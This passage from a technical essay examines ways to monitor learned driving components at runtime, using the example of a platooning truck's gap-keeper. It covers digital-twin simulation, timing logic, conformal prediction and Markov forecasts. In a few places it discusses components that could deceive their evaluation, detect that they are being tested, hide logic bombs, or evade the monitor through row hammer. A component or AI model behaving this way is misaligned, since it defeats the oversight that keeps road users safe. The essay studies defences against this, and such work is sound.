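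Frequent releases also leave less time for testing. A hundred test trucks driving round the clock would need 192 days to collect the 460,500 hours that the target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour requires, so the manufacturer could make fewer than two releases a year. To release faster, it has to reuse some evidence from earlier versions or rely on parts that stay the same. At ten minutes each, the 460 staged stops take one truck about 77 hours, or two working weeks. Monthly releases are therefore realistic under the truck's plan, but only because the fallback, the monitor and the 22 m limit do not change.

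## The case for simulating a component before it acts

If regulators approve only fixed versions, a truck's gap-keeper can't use what it learns until the next release. Predictive simulation would let the truck use it sooner, as long as the truck first works out where the gap-keeper's next decisions would lead. Cioroaica, Kuhn and Buhnova proposed the method in *(Do Not) Trust in Ecosystems* (2019) for control software that vehicles download while in use. Cioroaica extended it with several groups of co-authors in papers up to 2022.

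The simulation tests whether the truck would still stop in time, whatever made its behaviour change. The method also works on a black box, a component whose inner workings the vehicle's maker cannot inspect. *Predictive Simulation within the Process of Building Trust* (2022) adds that the vehicle can judge possibly malicious code without running it, because it runs the digital twin instead.

Engineers could also train a second learning system to predict what the first will do. In their work on timing, Cioroaica and colleagues reject this because a predictor that keeps learning offers no guarantees either and is too opaque to support a safety argument. They prefer conventional simulation, which produces repeatable evidence because the same inputs always give the same result. If one of the simulation's models is wrong, however, the error will recur each time.

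### From download to first command

Preparation starts at design time, when engineers build simplified models of the component and of everything it interacts with, including the computer it runs on, other software, the vehicle and the surroundings. The component comes with its own model. All the models become digital twins once the vehicle feeds them live data.

Suppose the gap-keeper is following at 25 m and has learned a target of 14 m. The truck records its speed, the gap and the state of its brakes, and starts the simulation from those values. The gap-keeper's twin commands a slight acceleration. The twins of the engine and brakes then calculate the new speed, and the model of the road and the lead vehicle calculates the new gap, which the gap-keeper's twin uses to compute its next command. Because the models leave out most of the detail, the computer can simulate many seconds of driving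 in a fraction of a second.

An evaluation engine, a program that monitors all the twins together, then assesses the predicted effects. For the truck, it could check at every simulated moment whether the fallback would still stop in time if the leader braked hard. If the truck closes in at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks to 17 m after 8 seconds, and beyond that point the fallback would be too late. The engine therefore raises an alarm, and the truck switches to the fallback while the gap is still nearly 25 m. If the fallback would stop in time throughout the simulation, the engine outputs the simulated events in order, and the real gap-keeper may act.

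A slow, steady mistake like this one is easy to catch, even with a look-ahead shorter than 8 seconds. With a 5-second look-ahead, the alarm comes 3 seconds later, when the gap is still 22 m. If the truck starts a new simulation every half second, the gap shrinks by at most another half metre between checks.

Sudden changes are harder, because they may come from a driver who has not yet decided to change lanes. In their 2019 paper on monitoring, Cioroaica and colleagues propose simulating each of the most probable changes in the surroundings. For the truck, these might include a car cutting in or the leader braking hard. An improbable change, such as the leader hitting a stationary lorry and stopping much faster than its brakes allow, might not be simulated.

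The models have to be simple enough to run fast and accurate enough to be useful. Cioroaica and colleagues state both requirements but quantify neither. For the truck, overestimating the brakes by one fifth is enough to make the prediction useless. If the twin assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² when worn brakes manage only 5, the simulation will approve a gap of 17 m, although the truck needs almost 25 m.

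### Why a decision comes with a time

Cioroaica and colleagues have the monitor evaluate both a component's decision and Δt, the time the component takes to make it. If no result arrives within the safe interval, the vehicle must treat the component as potentially malicious and take countermeasures.

The earlier formula for the stopping gap shows why. Suppose the leader brakes hard and the gap-keeper responds with the correct command, to brake at 6 m/s². If the brakes take hold τ seconds after the leader's, the truck needs a gap of

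22τ + 22²/12 − 22²/16 = 22τ + 10.1 m.

With τ = 0.4 s this is about 19 m, so a truck following at 25 m stops with 6 m to spare. With the same command and τ = 0.8 s it is almost 28 m, and the truck hits the stationary leader at nearly 6 m/s.

The formula also gives the latest acceptable time for the brakes to take hold, which is about 0.68 s at a gap of 25 m, 0.54 s at 22 m and 0.31 s at 17 m. A fixed time limit would have to suit the shortest gap the truck ever uses, so it would reject many decisions that are fast enough at longer gaps. The simulation can instead calculate the limit for the current situation.

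A component may decide late because its hardware is slower than its developers expected or because another program is using the processor, so a late decision does not prove bad intent. The reason for the delay makes no difference to the fallback, since the truck needs to brake either way.

### The behaviour signature

If the simulated run is safe, its results become the specification for the real component. The vehicle records the events in the run, and *Predictive Simulation for Building Trust Within Service-Based Ecosystems*, by Cioroaica, Daoudagh and Marchetti, defines the valid behaviour signature by the order, type and number of these events. The monitor then compares the real component's events with this signature.

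In a later design for robots, Cioroaica and colleagues separate normal events, such as receiving an input, from decision events, such as a command to increase speed, which cross the boundary of the component. In the truck, the signature might consist of reading the radar, reading the leader's message and sending one command for mild acceleration. The monitor would detect if the gap-keeper sent the command twice or before reading the radar.

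A learning component rarely repeats its twin's output exactly, so the twin has to allow a range of values. In the 2019 design, the real component may be far more complex than its twin as long as it stays within the twin's limits. If those limits are narrow, every improvement raises an alarm, which defeats the purpose of letting the component learn. Wider limits permit more learning, but the simulation then has to show that even the worst permitted value is safe. If the twin allows any following distance between 14 m and 30 m, a safe run at 25 m does not show that 14 m is safe.

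Alternatively, the twin can control the vehicle itself once it has passed the evaluation. The truck then does exactly what the simulation tested, but the twin's simplified behaviour leaves out most of what the gap-keeper has learned.

The simulation looks ahead, but the monitor can notice a deviation only when the real component makes a different decision from its twin. A gap-keeper that behaves well in simulation and badly on the road can therefore issue a bad command before the monitor notices. The monitor can then block the command or start the fallback, which still needs its 17 m. The twin may also not stay faithful to a component that has learned or that could deceive the evaluation.

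The monitor also observes only what passes through the declared interfaces, and Cioroaica and colleagues limit the 2019 method to components that affect each other in no other way. One of their own example attacks, "row hammer", falls outside that limit. The attacking software reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells leak their charge, which can change another program's data without any message between the two. The monitor might later detect the damage in the other program's behaviour, but it would have no event linking the damage to its cause.

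### How trust grows over repeated runs

One safe simulation justifies only one decision, so the vehicle needs a record of many before it gives the gap-keeper lasting control. Cioroaica and colleagues describe two ways to build such a record. In the monitoring paper, a twin that keeps behaving well in the virtual environment gains trust and may, over time, control the real system. In the founding paper, trust in the twin grows as the real component keeps doing what its twin did. Both records are necessary, because the simulations are good evidence that the component is safe only if the twin behaves safely and the component does what its twin did.

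As a condition for the virtual record, the monitoring paper requires the vehicle to evaluate every situation virtually before meeting it in reality, with far more virtual runs than real ones. A situation includes the behaviour, the time and external factors. Many copies of the simulation can run side by side, which makes rare misbehaviour more likely to appear in one of them. If a twin misbehaves in one out of 1,000 situations, a thousand runs of situations chosen at random have a 63% chance of exposing it, and about 4,600 runs have a 99% chance. At ten seconds of driving per run and 100 times real speed, one computer would finish the 4,600 runs in less than eight minutes.

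These numbers hold only if the simulated situations include the one that matters and the twin contains the fault. The second condition conflicts with another part of the design. Cioroaica and colleagues want to restrict the twin to something like a table of expected values so that it cannot detect that it is being evaluated. Such a table cannot contain a logic bomb, so no number of runs would reveal one in the real component, and the monitor would have to find it.

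None of this gives a rule for how much trust a given record justifies. Slides from 2019 by Cioroaica and colleagues list computing a trust level accurately among the open challenges, along with accurate twins, realistic scenarios and the uncertainty of the simulation.

### A robot that tries out its own actions

The best experimental evidence comes from a related method that is older and simpler. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulator that tries out the robot's possible next actions before it chooses one. The robot had to cross an arena about two metres long, representing a corridor, while five other robots moved around in it, representing pedestrians looking at their phones.

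A camera system tracked all six robots. Each possible action was to head for one point on a grid. For each action, the simulator calculated where all the robots would go over roughly the next ten seconds, including how they would turn away from the walls and from each other. It classed an action as dangerous if another robot would come within 22 cm. Each action's base value was higher the more it helped the robot towards its goal, and a dangerous action lost a hundred times the highest base value. The robot chose the action with the highest total.

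The engine repeated this about twice a second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second cycle it could cover 300 seconds of movement, enough to simulate 30 actions for ten seconds each. To save computation, the engine ignored targets and other robots outside a certain area around the robot. It also varied how far ahead it simulated each action, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe result, it extended the next simulation of that action by 50%. After a dangerous result, it shortened the simulation by 20% and ran it again immediately.

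Looking further ahead is not always better, because prediction errors accumulate. Blum and colleagues point out that a robot with an unlimited look-ahead would almost certainly find danger at the end of every action and stay where it was. The same could happen to a truck, since some car will cut in at a bad moment if the simulated journey is long enough. An evaluation engine that counted every such event would never let the truck follow another vehicle.

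For comparison, the robot also made the crossing without the engine, driving straight ahead and using only its infrared sensors to avoid obstacles. Blum and colleagues ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times purely in simulation, and obtained these averages:

| | Real robots, sensors only | Real robots, with engine | Simulation, sensors only | Simulation, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
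| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to reach the goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

With real robots, the engine cut by more than 90% the share of time that the robot was in danger, defined as being less than 22 cm from another robot. But the robot travelled 37% further and took 61% longer. The sensors alone also prevented collisions, so the experiment does not show how many crashes the engine would avert.

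With the engine, the real robot spent about six times as large a share of its time in danger as the simulated one (last figures in the first row). The simulated share may be slightly too low or too high, because Blum and colleagues discarded runs in which simulated robots got stuck on walls. The difference arose even though conditions were very favourable. The simulated robots ran exactly the same control code as the real ones, the camera system measured positions almost without error, and the robot moved at no more than 10 cm per second. A truck at 22 m/s would have to predict human drivers from radar data, and its simulation would contain only a simplified version of the gap-keeper.

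The two methods also differ in how they handle a bad decision. The consequence engine had a fixed list of actions, so if the best one was dangerous, the robot took the next best. Cioroaica and colleagues simulate whatever the twin decides, without a fixed list. This suits a component that may learn something its designers never thought of, but if its decision is unsafe, the vehicle's only alternative is the fallback. In traffic, braking to a stop could be more dangerous than keeping a slightly short gap.

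### Robots that predict together

Only one robot in the corridor experiment used an internal simulation to predict what would happen next. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) notes that this was true of nearly all such experiments by the same research group, and raises the question of what happens when two robots with internal simulations approach each other like pedestrians on a pavement. Each robot would have to predict the other's next move, which would depend on the other's prediction of what it will do. Two trucks in a platoon would face the same problem if both ran simulations.

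The 2022 design by Cioroaica and colleagues avoids this by making one prediction for both. In their example, two different robots carry a load together while an obstacle approaches. The method has nine steps in three phases, which run partly on the robots and partly in the cloud.

In the learning phase, each robot senses its own state and its surroundings, selects the models that fit the situation, and shares them along with its data. In the prediction phase, cloud computers run both robots' models together and record how the robots would react as "images". A program called the Safety Evaluator compares these images with a set of safety claims and goals. In the reaction phase, the robots adjust their movements, share information to stay synchronised, and monitor whether new situations match the ones already evaluated.

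Sending every decision to the cloud would be too slow in an emergency, so the design has two shortcuts. If a robot recognises a situation for which it has an approved image, it can react at once. For each range of values it approves, the cloud also specifies a minimum set of safe events that the robot can trigger if an obstacle suddenly appears. The robot makes the final decision. In a platoon, for example, the cloud might approve gaps from 22 m to 25 m for the next minute and specify plain braking as the safe event for that range. A truck that lost its connection could still follow these instructions.

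Cioroaica and colleagues split each twin into three models, which cover timing, function and communication, to make the simulation fast. Each model can be as simple as a table or as detailed as the full program. They do not discuss one drawback of the split, which is that the timing model can show how long a delay is but not whether it is dangerous. Whether a message that arrives 0.8 s late causes a collision depends on the gap and the speed, which belong to the functional model, so someone has to combine the two models to find out.

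Cioroaica and colleagues presented the design in a short research paper while it was still at an early stage. They listed seven open challenges and addressed one, coordinating the different models. The underlying simulation platform could already test control software that avoids stationary obstacles. The framework itself was still being built, and they planned to study its feasibility before any quantitative test.

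### Services outside the vehicle

Modern vehicles also depend on software that runs elsewhere, such as a cloud service that sends speed advice to a platoon. For these services, Cioroaica and colleagues build the twin from the service's Swagger specification, a machine-readable description of the requests it accepts and the responses it can return. This is much easier than modelling a neural network, because developers who publish a web service often have to write such a description anyway.

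The service also comes with an "interface of trust", which contains evidence from design-time tests. A test generator produces many sequences of requests, including unusual ones, and the twin responds to them in a protected virtual environment. The vehicle compares the responses with the interface of trust and derives rules that separate acceptable from hazardous behaviour. When the real service runs, the monitor checks it against the resulting signature.

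The vehicle may skip the prediction if the design-time evidence is good enough. Skipping it saves time when a service never changes, but would bring back the original problem for a component that keeps learning, because the evidence may describe an earlier version of the component.

The most useful part of this extension is its account of what a mismatch can mean. If the prediction rejects a sequence of requests but the real service completes it, Cioroaica and colleagues say the provider may have improved the service or somebody may have activated a logic bomb. If the prediction accepts a sequence but the real service fails, the cause may be an ordinary breakdown or an attack that floods the service with requests. The first case is the ambiguity of learning again, and the simulation does not remove it, so a person at the company that owns the service has to investigate. In the meantime, the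 truck would have to ignore the speed advice and keep its distance.

Delay also limits this method. Cioroaica and colleagues want the simulation to run on the vehicle itself and would use the cloud only when response time is not crucial and the data are not private. Their paper describes the steps but reports no experiment with them, and it leaves the exact definition of a twin for web services to future work.

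### A formal model of timing

The most detailed part of the programme is the 2022 timing model. Cioroaica and colleagues wanted a way to state precisely that something must happen neither too early nor too late. When such a model is fed live data, they call it a temporal digital twin.

They started from linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events follow each other, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. Their model is a structure

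M = ⟨K, T, ⊨⟩.

K is the set of vehicles, and each vehicle has a minimum and a maximum delay. T is the set of points in time. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", so "a, t ⊨ A" means that statement A holds for vehicle a at time t. The words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" have their usual meanings. The model has no expressions for "all" or "some", which keeps the computation light enough for small devices.

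What is new is the operator ♦, "in the future". In ordinary temporal logic, "eventually A" is true if A holds at any later time, even years later. That is of no use to a truck that needs room for a car now. The model therefore restricts the operator to a window. Let d₂ be the minimum delay and d₁ the maximum delay, so that the window opens at m = t + d₂ and closes at h = t + d₁. Then a, t ⊨ ♦A is true exactly when there is a time point s for which

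- s lies inside the window, so m < s < h,
- A holds at s, and
- A also holds at every time point u between t and s.

The last condition requires A to hold without interruption from just after t until some moment in the window, which makes this operator different from "eventually with a deadline".

The worked example concerns a vehicle called Follower 1, which receives a request to open a gap at t = 01:25:54. The minimum delay is 2 seconds and the maximum is 15 seconds. The window runs from m = 01:25:56 to h = 01:26:11. The statement to check is

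Follower 1, 01:25:54 ⊨ ♦(gap-opening request) ∨ (gap-opening completed),

where ∨ means "or". Cioroaica and colleagues consider two outcomes. If the request still holds at 01:26:03, they count the behaviour as valid, whether or not the gap is open yet. If at 01:25:58 the request no longer holds and the gap is not open either, they count it as invalid, because the follower has dropped the request without carrying it out.

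The printed value of h doesn't match its definition. By the definition, h should be 15 seconds after t, which is 01:26:09, but the printed value is 17 seconds after t and 15 seconds after m. If the follower finishes opening the gap at 01:26:10, it is late by the definition and on time by the example. At 22 m/s, the truck covers 44 m in the two seconds between those deadlines.

A deeper problem is that the operator cannot express that a manoeuvre should finish by a deadline, which is what a following truck needs. If an engineer applies it to the result and writes ♦(gap-opening completed), the last condition requires the gap to be complete at the first time point after the request, which no truck can achieve. The operator does suit a request that should stay active.

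Even for requests, the maximum delay has almost no effect. The definition needs only one suitable time point in the window, and the earliest is enough. Suppose the log has an entry every second and the request holds at 01:25:55, 01:25:56 and 01:25:57 but not at 01:25:58. Then s = 01:25:57 satisfies all three conditions, so the statement is true. Yet this case is invalid in the example, where the accompanying explanation requires the request to hold at every moment up to h, a stricter rule than the definition.

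The rule also accepts a follower that does nothing. If the truck keeps the request active until 01:26:11 but never makes room, the statement is true throughout and the model reports no malicious behaviour, although the car cutting in would be in serious danger. A fairly simple fix would be to use temporal logic's "until" operator to require that the request hold until the gap is complete, and that the gap be complete before h. A follower would then pass if it finished at 01:26:05 and fail if it had not finished by 01:26:11.

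With that repair, a prediction could be useful. If the temporal twin calculates at 01:25:54 that the gap will not be ready until 01:26:14, the vehicle can react at once. An ordinary timer would have to wait 17 seconds for the deadline to pass, which is a long delay when another car is alongside.

Before any of this runs on a vehicle, engineers are supposed to check the timing model against the component. Cioroaica and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If neither has a fault, the situation is ideal. If both have the same fault, the prediction is still fair, because the simulation will show the faulty behaviour and its effects. If they have different faults, the result is "dishonest trust". Cioroaica and colleagues omit the case where only one has a fault, which would be just as misleading because the simulation would again not match the real component.

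### The evidence so far

Cioroaica and colleagues tried the timing model on open data from AUTOPILOT, a European project on automated driving that recorded vehicles forming a platoon in live traffic. They selected the entries from 14:23:03.120 to 14:23:03.600 on 3 October 2018, which cover 0.48 seconds of driving. The minimum delay in their example is 2 seconds, so the excerpt is too short to reach the start of the window, and the times in the example fall outside the excerpt.

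The paper presents the work as an initial proof of concept, and it is fair to judge it as one. It shows that engineers can write timing rules for a platoon in a compact notation. It promises "quantified evidence of trust", but the model answers only yes or no. The paper does not report how many delays the model would detect, how often it would raise a false alarm or how fast the twin runs. The researchers also used the log to guide the model's design and had no separate set of attacks to test it on.

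Several of the same researchers carried the method into BIECO, an EU-funded project on trust in software supply chains. *Towards enhanced monitoring framework with smart predictions* (Calabrò, Daoudagh and Marchetti, 2024) describes how the project feeds the predictions into a monitoring framework. Developers insert probes, small pieces of code that report events, into the system and its surroundings. The framework translates the predicted behaviour into rules, and a rule engine sends an alarm if the incoming events don't match the rules. A user can start with a rule in everyday language, such as a limit on simultaneous connections between two components, and then fill in the number.

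This is a real implementation that includes the predictive simulation tool. Calabrò and colleagues list four test cases: robots that navigate a warehouse-like environment, a gateway for smart electricity grids, an investment platform that uses AI, and a small automated factory. They give no details of the evaluation for confidentiality reasons, and say that validation is still in progress.

The project's last periodic report, CORDIS's *Building Trust in Ecosystems and Ecosystem Components*, covers March 2022 to August 2023. It reports that the partners deployed the BIECO tools in three industrial cases, in energy, electric mobility and finance. They analysed over 350 source files, found 60 of them vulnerable, and defined 75 security and privacy claims. These figures cover only code inspection and the writing of security rules. CORDIS also states that combining predictive simulation with monitoring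 can detect untrusted behaviour, but gives no detection rate. *Trial by Twin* (2025), a later offshoot listed by Lasaris, applies behaviour prediction to trust between drones.

The strongest measurements in favor of looking ahead come from slow robots that know each other's software perfectly. The method for unknown, learning components has an architecture and a partial implementation, but these papers report no detection rate for it. This is weak support for putting the method in charge of a truck, though it doesn't show that the method fails. The corridor experiment gives some reason to expect that simulation helps when the models are good.

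False alarms deserve as much attention as missed dangers. If a truck makes one decision per second and the evaluation engine wrongly rejects one safe decision in 10,000, the fallback will brake the truck unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours. Drivers behind the truck would not expect it to brake, and an operator might well switch the system off after the first day.

The missing tests are practical to run. Engineers could test for missed dangers with the 460 staged commands described earlier, which would have to include late decisions as well as wrong ones. To show with 99% confidence that the truck brakes without cause no more than once in 100 hours, they would need about 460 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm. Ten trucks, each driving 50 hours a week, would complete that in less than a week. Both tests would have to use a gap-keeper that has been learning on the road for some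 time, with whatever twin it has by then.

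## The case for forecasting violations from observed behaviour

The Fraunhofer method depends on a digital twin that comes with the component. An operator who has no twin, or doubts the supplier's, can instead use recordings of the truck to train a program that predicts the gap for the next few seconds from the last few seconds of driving. The operator can also compare the program's earlier forecasts with the recordings and attach a measured error rate to each new forecast.

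### What to forecast

Many mistakes by the learning component are harmless. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. They therefore forecast a safety metric, which measures how close the whole system is to breaking a safety requirement, rather than looking for the component's mistakes. For the truck, this metric could be the gap minus the 17 m that the fallback needs. The forecaster uses past values of the metric, the component's recent outputs and conditions such as the weather. Like predictive simulation, it works on a black box, and it does not need the component's training data.

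Unfamiliar data are not a reliable sign of danger either. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) simulated a cart that moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and varied the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the controller still kept the pole up, so an alarm for unfamiliar data would have stopped it unnecessarily.

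### From past errors to a safety margin

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a forecaster's past errors to bound its next error. Suppose the truck forecasts the smallest gap it will have in the next five seconds. The operator then takes these steps.

1. Collect n past forecasts from drives that played no part in training the forecaster. For each, subtract the actual smallest gap from the forecast one. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
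2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable share of forecasts for which the bound fails, and take the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". Call this error C.
4. Subtract C from the new forecast. If the result is at least 17 m, the truck continues. Otherwise the fallback starts.

With 199 past errors and δ = 0.05, C is the 190th smallest error, because 200 × 0.95 = 190. Suppose the smallest gap in the forecast is 22 m. If C is 4 m, subtracting it leaves 18 m and the truck continues. With the same forecast but a C of 6 m, 16 m is left and the fallback starts.

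The new error is not yet known, but if nothing sets it apart from the 199 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the errors are sorted by size. In 190 of those places it is no larger than C, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. This works for any forecaster, but a crude one will have a large C and make the truck brake often.

A bound with a lower failure rate needs more past errors. With 18 errors and δ = 0.05, the position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th error, so the method gives no finite bound. The method needs at least 19 errors to reach 95% and 999 to reach 99.9%. A bound that failed on only about three decisions in a billion, as the truck's target requires, would need more than 300 million, so conformal prediction does not remove the shortage of evidence about very rare failures.

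### What the 95% means

The 95% is an average over many cases and may not hold for the present one. Suppose a tenth of all forecasts concern wet roads, and the bound fails for 41% of these but only 1% of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5%, as the operator specified, even though the margin fails about two times in five for a truck in the rain.

The method guarantees that in at most 5% of all cases the truck continues and the gap then becomes too short. The error rate among decisions to continue can be higher. If the truck continues in only half of all cases, up to 10% of those decisions could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past errors that could have been collected. With 199 past errors, the long-run success rate of one particular C will usually lie between about 92% and 98%.

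All of this requires exchangeability, the assumption that if someone shuffled the old errors and the new one, nobody could tell from the values which was new. Errors from consecutive seconds of one trip violate this assumption, because a forecast that is too optimistic now will probably still be too optimistic a second later. Lin and colleagues therefore took their past errors from separate runs, using one randomly chosen stretch from each. The truck's 199 errors should likewise come from 199 trips, which a large fleet can collect in a day. Worn brakes, the first snow, or a gap-keeper that keeps learning can also break the assumption.

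### Rules with deadlines

Some safety rules are more complicated than a minimum gap. For example, a follower may have to make room for another car within 15 seconds of a request. The timing operator of Cioroaica and colleagues could not express this rule, but signal temporal logic can. This notation combines limits on measured quantities with terms such as "always" and "eventually within 15 seconds". It also gives each drive a robustness value, the amount by which the drive keeps or breaks the rule. If the gap must always be at least 17 m, the robustness is the smallest gap minus 17 m. If the gap must reach 30 m at some point within 15 seconds, the robustness is the largest gap in that time minus 30 m.

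*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies conformal prediction to this value. A neural network forecasts the system's movement, and a formula calculates the robustness of the forecast. The bound C comes from errors in past robustness predictions. If the predicted robustness exceeds C, the monitor predicts that the system will satisfy the rule. Because the network predicts only movement, engineers can change the rule without retraining the network. They only have to recalculate C from the stored runs.

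Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect version, which puts a bound on the forecast for each future moment and then assumes the worst case within those bounds. This shows which part of a rule is at risk and when. But the moments have to share the permitted 5%. With 200 moments, each gets 0.025%, so the method needs at least 3,999 past runs instead of 19.

They tested both versions on a simulated F-16 fighter during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The aircraft had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They trained the network on 1,520 flights, took the past errors from another 5,680, and tested on 100 more. With the direct version and δ = 0.05, the error stayed within the bound in 96 of the 100 test flights.

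In a driving simulator, two programs steered a car through a long left turn. Each had 700 runs for training, 200 for measuring past errors and 100 for testing, which was too few for the indirect version. One rule limited how far the car could stray from the middle of the lane, and the bound held in 95 of the 100 test runs for each program. The other rule required a car that had strayed to return within five seconds and stay close to the middle for five more. The bound held in 98 runs for one program and 92 for the other, which is within the range of chance.

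Lindemann and colleagues also checked whether the rule held whenever the monitor gave the all-clear. Between 98 and 100 of every 100 runs passed. But a run without an all-clear passes automatically, so a monitor that never gave one would score 100, and the score doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. Each run also contained only one forecast, made at a fixed moment. A truck would have to repeat the forecast throughout its trip, and each repetition raises the chance that at least one bound will fail. Lindemann and colleagues call their method computationally simple but report no running times.

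### When conditions become unfamiliar

In those tests, the past errors and the new runs came from the same conditions. Lin and colleagues studied changed conditions. They simulated a small racing car that drove round a square of corridors using 21 laser distance measurements, then removed three or five of the measurements or added noise to all of them. In a second simulation, they tested a race car with up to five other vehicles on the track, although its controller had learned to drive with only one. The monitor forecast the next five time steps and raised an alarm if the car was about to come too close to an obstacle. The controllers did not learn during these tests.

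Ordinary conformal bounds should have held 90% of the time. In the corridors, they held 92% of the time under familiar conditions and 88% with five measurements missing, but only 72% with the strongest noise. On the track, they held 83% of the time with one other vehicle and 64% with five. Lin and colleagues explain that consecutive moments of a drive are not exchangeable with the earlier errors. The bound on the track also rested on only about ten past errors, so its coverage could vary a lot by chance.

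Adaptive conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues use instead, changes the permitted failure rate as results come in:

δ(t + 1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t)).

δ is the target failure rate, δ(t) is the working value at step t, and γ sets how fast δ(t) changes. The error e(t) is 1 if the latest bound failed and 0 if it held. With the paper's values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each failure lowers δ(t) by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the margin. These changes balance at nine successes per failure, so the long-run failure rate approaches 10% without assuming exchangeability.

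The guarantee is looser over short runs, however. After T steps, it allows an average failure rate of up to 10% plus (δ + γ)/(γT), where the second term is 21/T with these values. The corridor runs lasted at most 200 steps, over which the bound could fail about 20% of the time without violating the guarantee. The allowed rate falls to 11% after 2,100 steps.

Wider margins also cause more false alarms. To limit these, Lin and colleagues have the monitor save the stretches of driving that it forecast badly. A program groups similar stretches and trains an additional forecaster on each group. The monitor uses whichever forecaster fits the current situation best. Retraining the original forecaster would not have been enough. In one example, the retrained version was better at corners but had lost its accuracy on the straights.

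The table compares four versions of the monitor. Each cell gives the share of violations that version caught, followed by the share of its alarms that were justified.

| | Five measurements missing | Strongest noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal margin | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Adaptive margin | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
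| Adaptive margin, extra forecasters | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

When measurements were missing, the adaptive margin caught no more violations than the ordinary one, and nearly all the improvement came from the extra forecasters. With five other vehicles on the track, the full method caught almost every violation, but 41% of its alarms were false. Its warnings in these three conditions came on average 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, out of a possible five. Lin and colleagues do not report how long the calculations took, though they warn that retraining forecasters can take a lot of computation. They also gave the monitor exact positions for the car and every obstacle, which a truck's radar cannot provide.

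### Choosing a forecaster

A more accurate forecaster needs a smaller margin. Sharifi and colleagues compared four types of neural network on two simulated tasks. In the first, an aircraft taxied along a runway while a learned component estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images. The aircraft had to stay within 5 m of the line and within 5° of its direction. They ran 1,996 scenarios of about 200 seconds each, with different times of day, cloud cover and starting positions. In many of them, the system followed an imaginary line parallel to the real one but more than 5 m away. A monitor that relied on the component's own estimates could easily have missed this, but the forecasters also received the true distance.

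The second task was to keep a car in its lane in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The data, from an earlier study, were 175 stretches of driving averaging 17.5 seconds, less than 1% of the amount for the aircraft. In both tasks the networks predicted three seconds ahead, about the minimum time a person needs to take over a vehicle at 30 miles per hour. Sharifi and colleagues trained and tested each network 30 times to even out the effects of chance.

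The networks forecast a range of possible values, and the monitor bases its warning on the pessimistic end. At the 95% level, the score therefore penalises underestimating the danger 19 times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount. A lower score is better.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which predicts the whole three seconds at once, scored 0.005 for the aircraft's distance from the centreline, against 0.016 to 0.026 for the other three models, and 0.158 for its direction, against 0.296 to 0.541. It led by much less for the car, with 0.098 against 0.119 to 0.137, and was the worst of the four in the middle of the forecast range. The smaller amount of data for the car may explain this. Sharifi and colleagues also found it the most accurate at predicting imminent violations, and they judge its latency and use of computing resources acceptable.

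The network's own 95% level carries no guarantee, because it is just another learned output. Engineers could add a guarantee by applying the conformal steps to the pessimistic forecasts. If the network has learned to make more pessimistic forecasts on wet roads, the truck gets a wider margin in the rain, and the past errors correct the average margin.

### Counting how often danger followed

An operator can also sort driving into a few states and count how often each state is followed by each of the states. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the truck records its state once a second as "comfortable" if the gap is at least 22 m, "close" if it is at least 17 m but less than 22 m, and "unsafe" if it is less than 17 m. The counts in this example are invented.

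| Current state | Comfortable next | Close next | Unsafe next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable (1,000 seconds) | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Close (100 seconds) | 30 | 60 | 10 |

A close truck therefore has a 10% chance of being unsafe one second later. To be unsafe within two seconds, it can become unsafe at once, or stay close for a second and then become unsafe:

0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.16.

A comfortable truck would first have to become close, so its chance of being unsafe within two seconds is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. For three seconds, the calculation takes one step and then uses the two-second results. From "close", this gives

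0.10 + 0.60 × 0.16 + 0.30 × 0.002 ≈ 0.20,

and from "comfortable"

0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.16 ≈ 0.005.

If the operator requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe for three seconds, the fallback has to start whenever the truck is close. The requirement needs a time limit because the truck in this model never parks, so without one its chance of eventually becoming unsafe is 100% from either state.

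The forecast depends heavily on the choice of states. If the chain has a single "close" state, it assigns the same risk to a truck 20 m away that is falling back and one that is closing in at 2 m/s. Engineers can split the state in two, but each extra distinction leaves fewer observations per state.

Zero counts are another difficulty. No comfortable truck became unsafe within one second in the data, so the chain gives this a probability of zero. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard correction that adds one to the count of every physically possible transition. For rare events, this correction can affect the estimate more than the data do. The comfortable truck's probability becomes 1/1,003, or about 0.1% per second, which would mean three or four sudden unsafe gaps in an hour of comfortable driving, all produced by the correction.

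### Tests on vehicles and household agents

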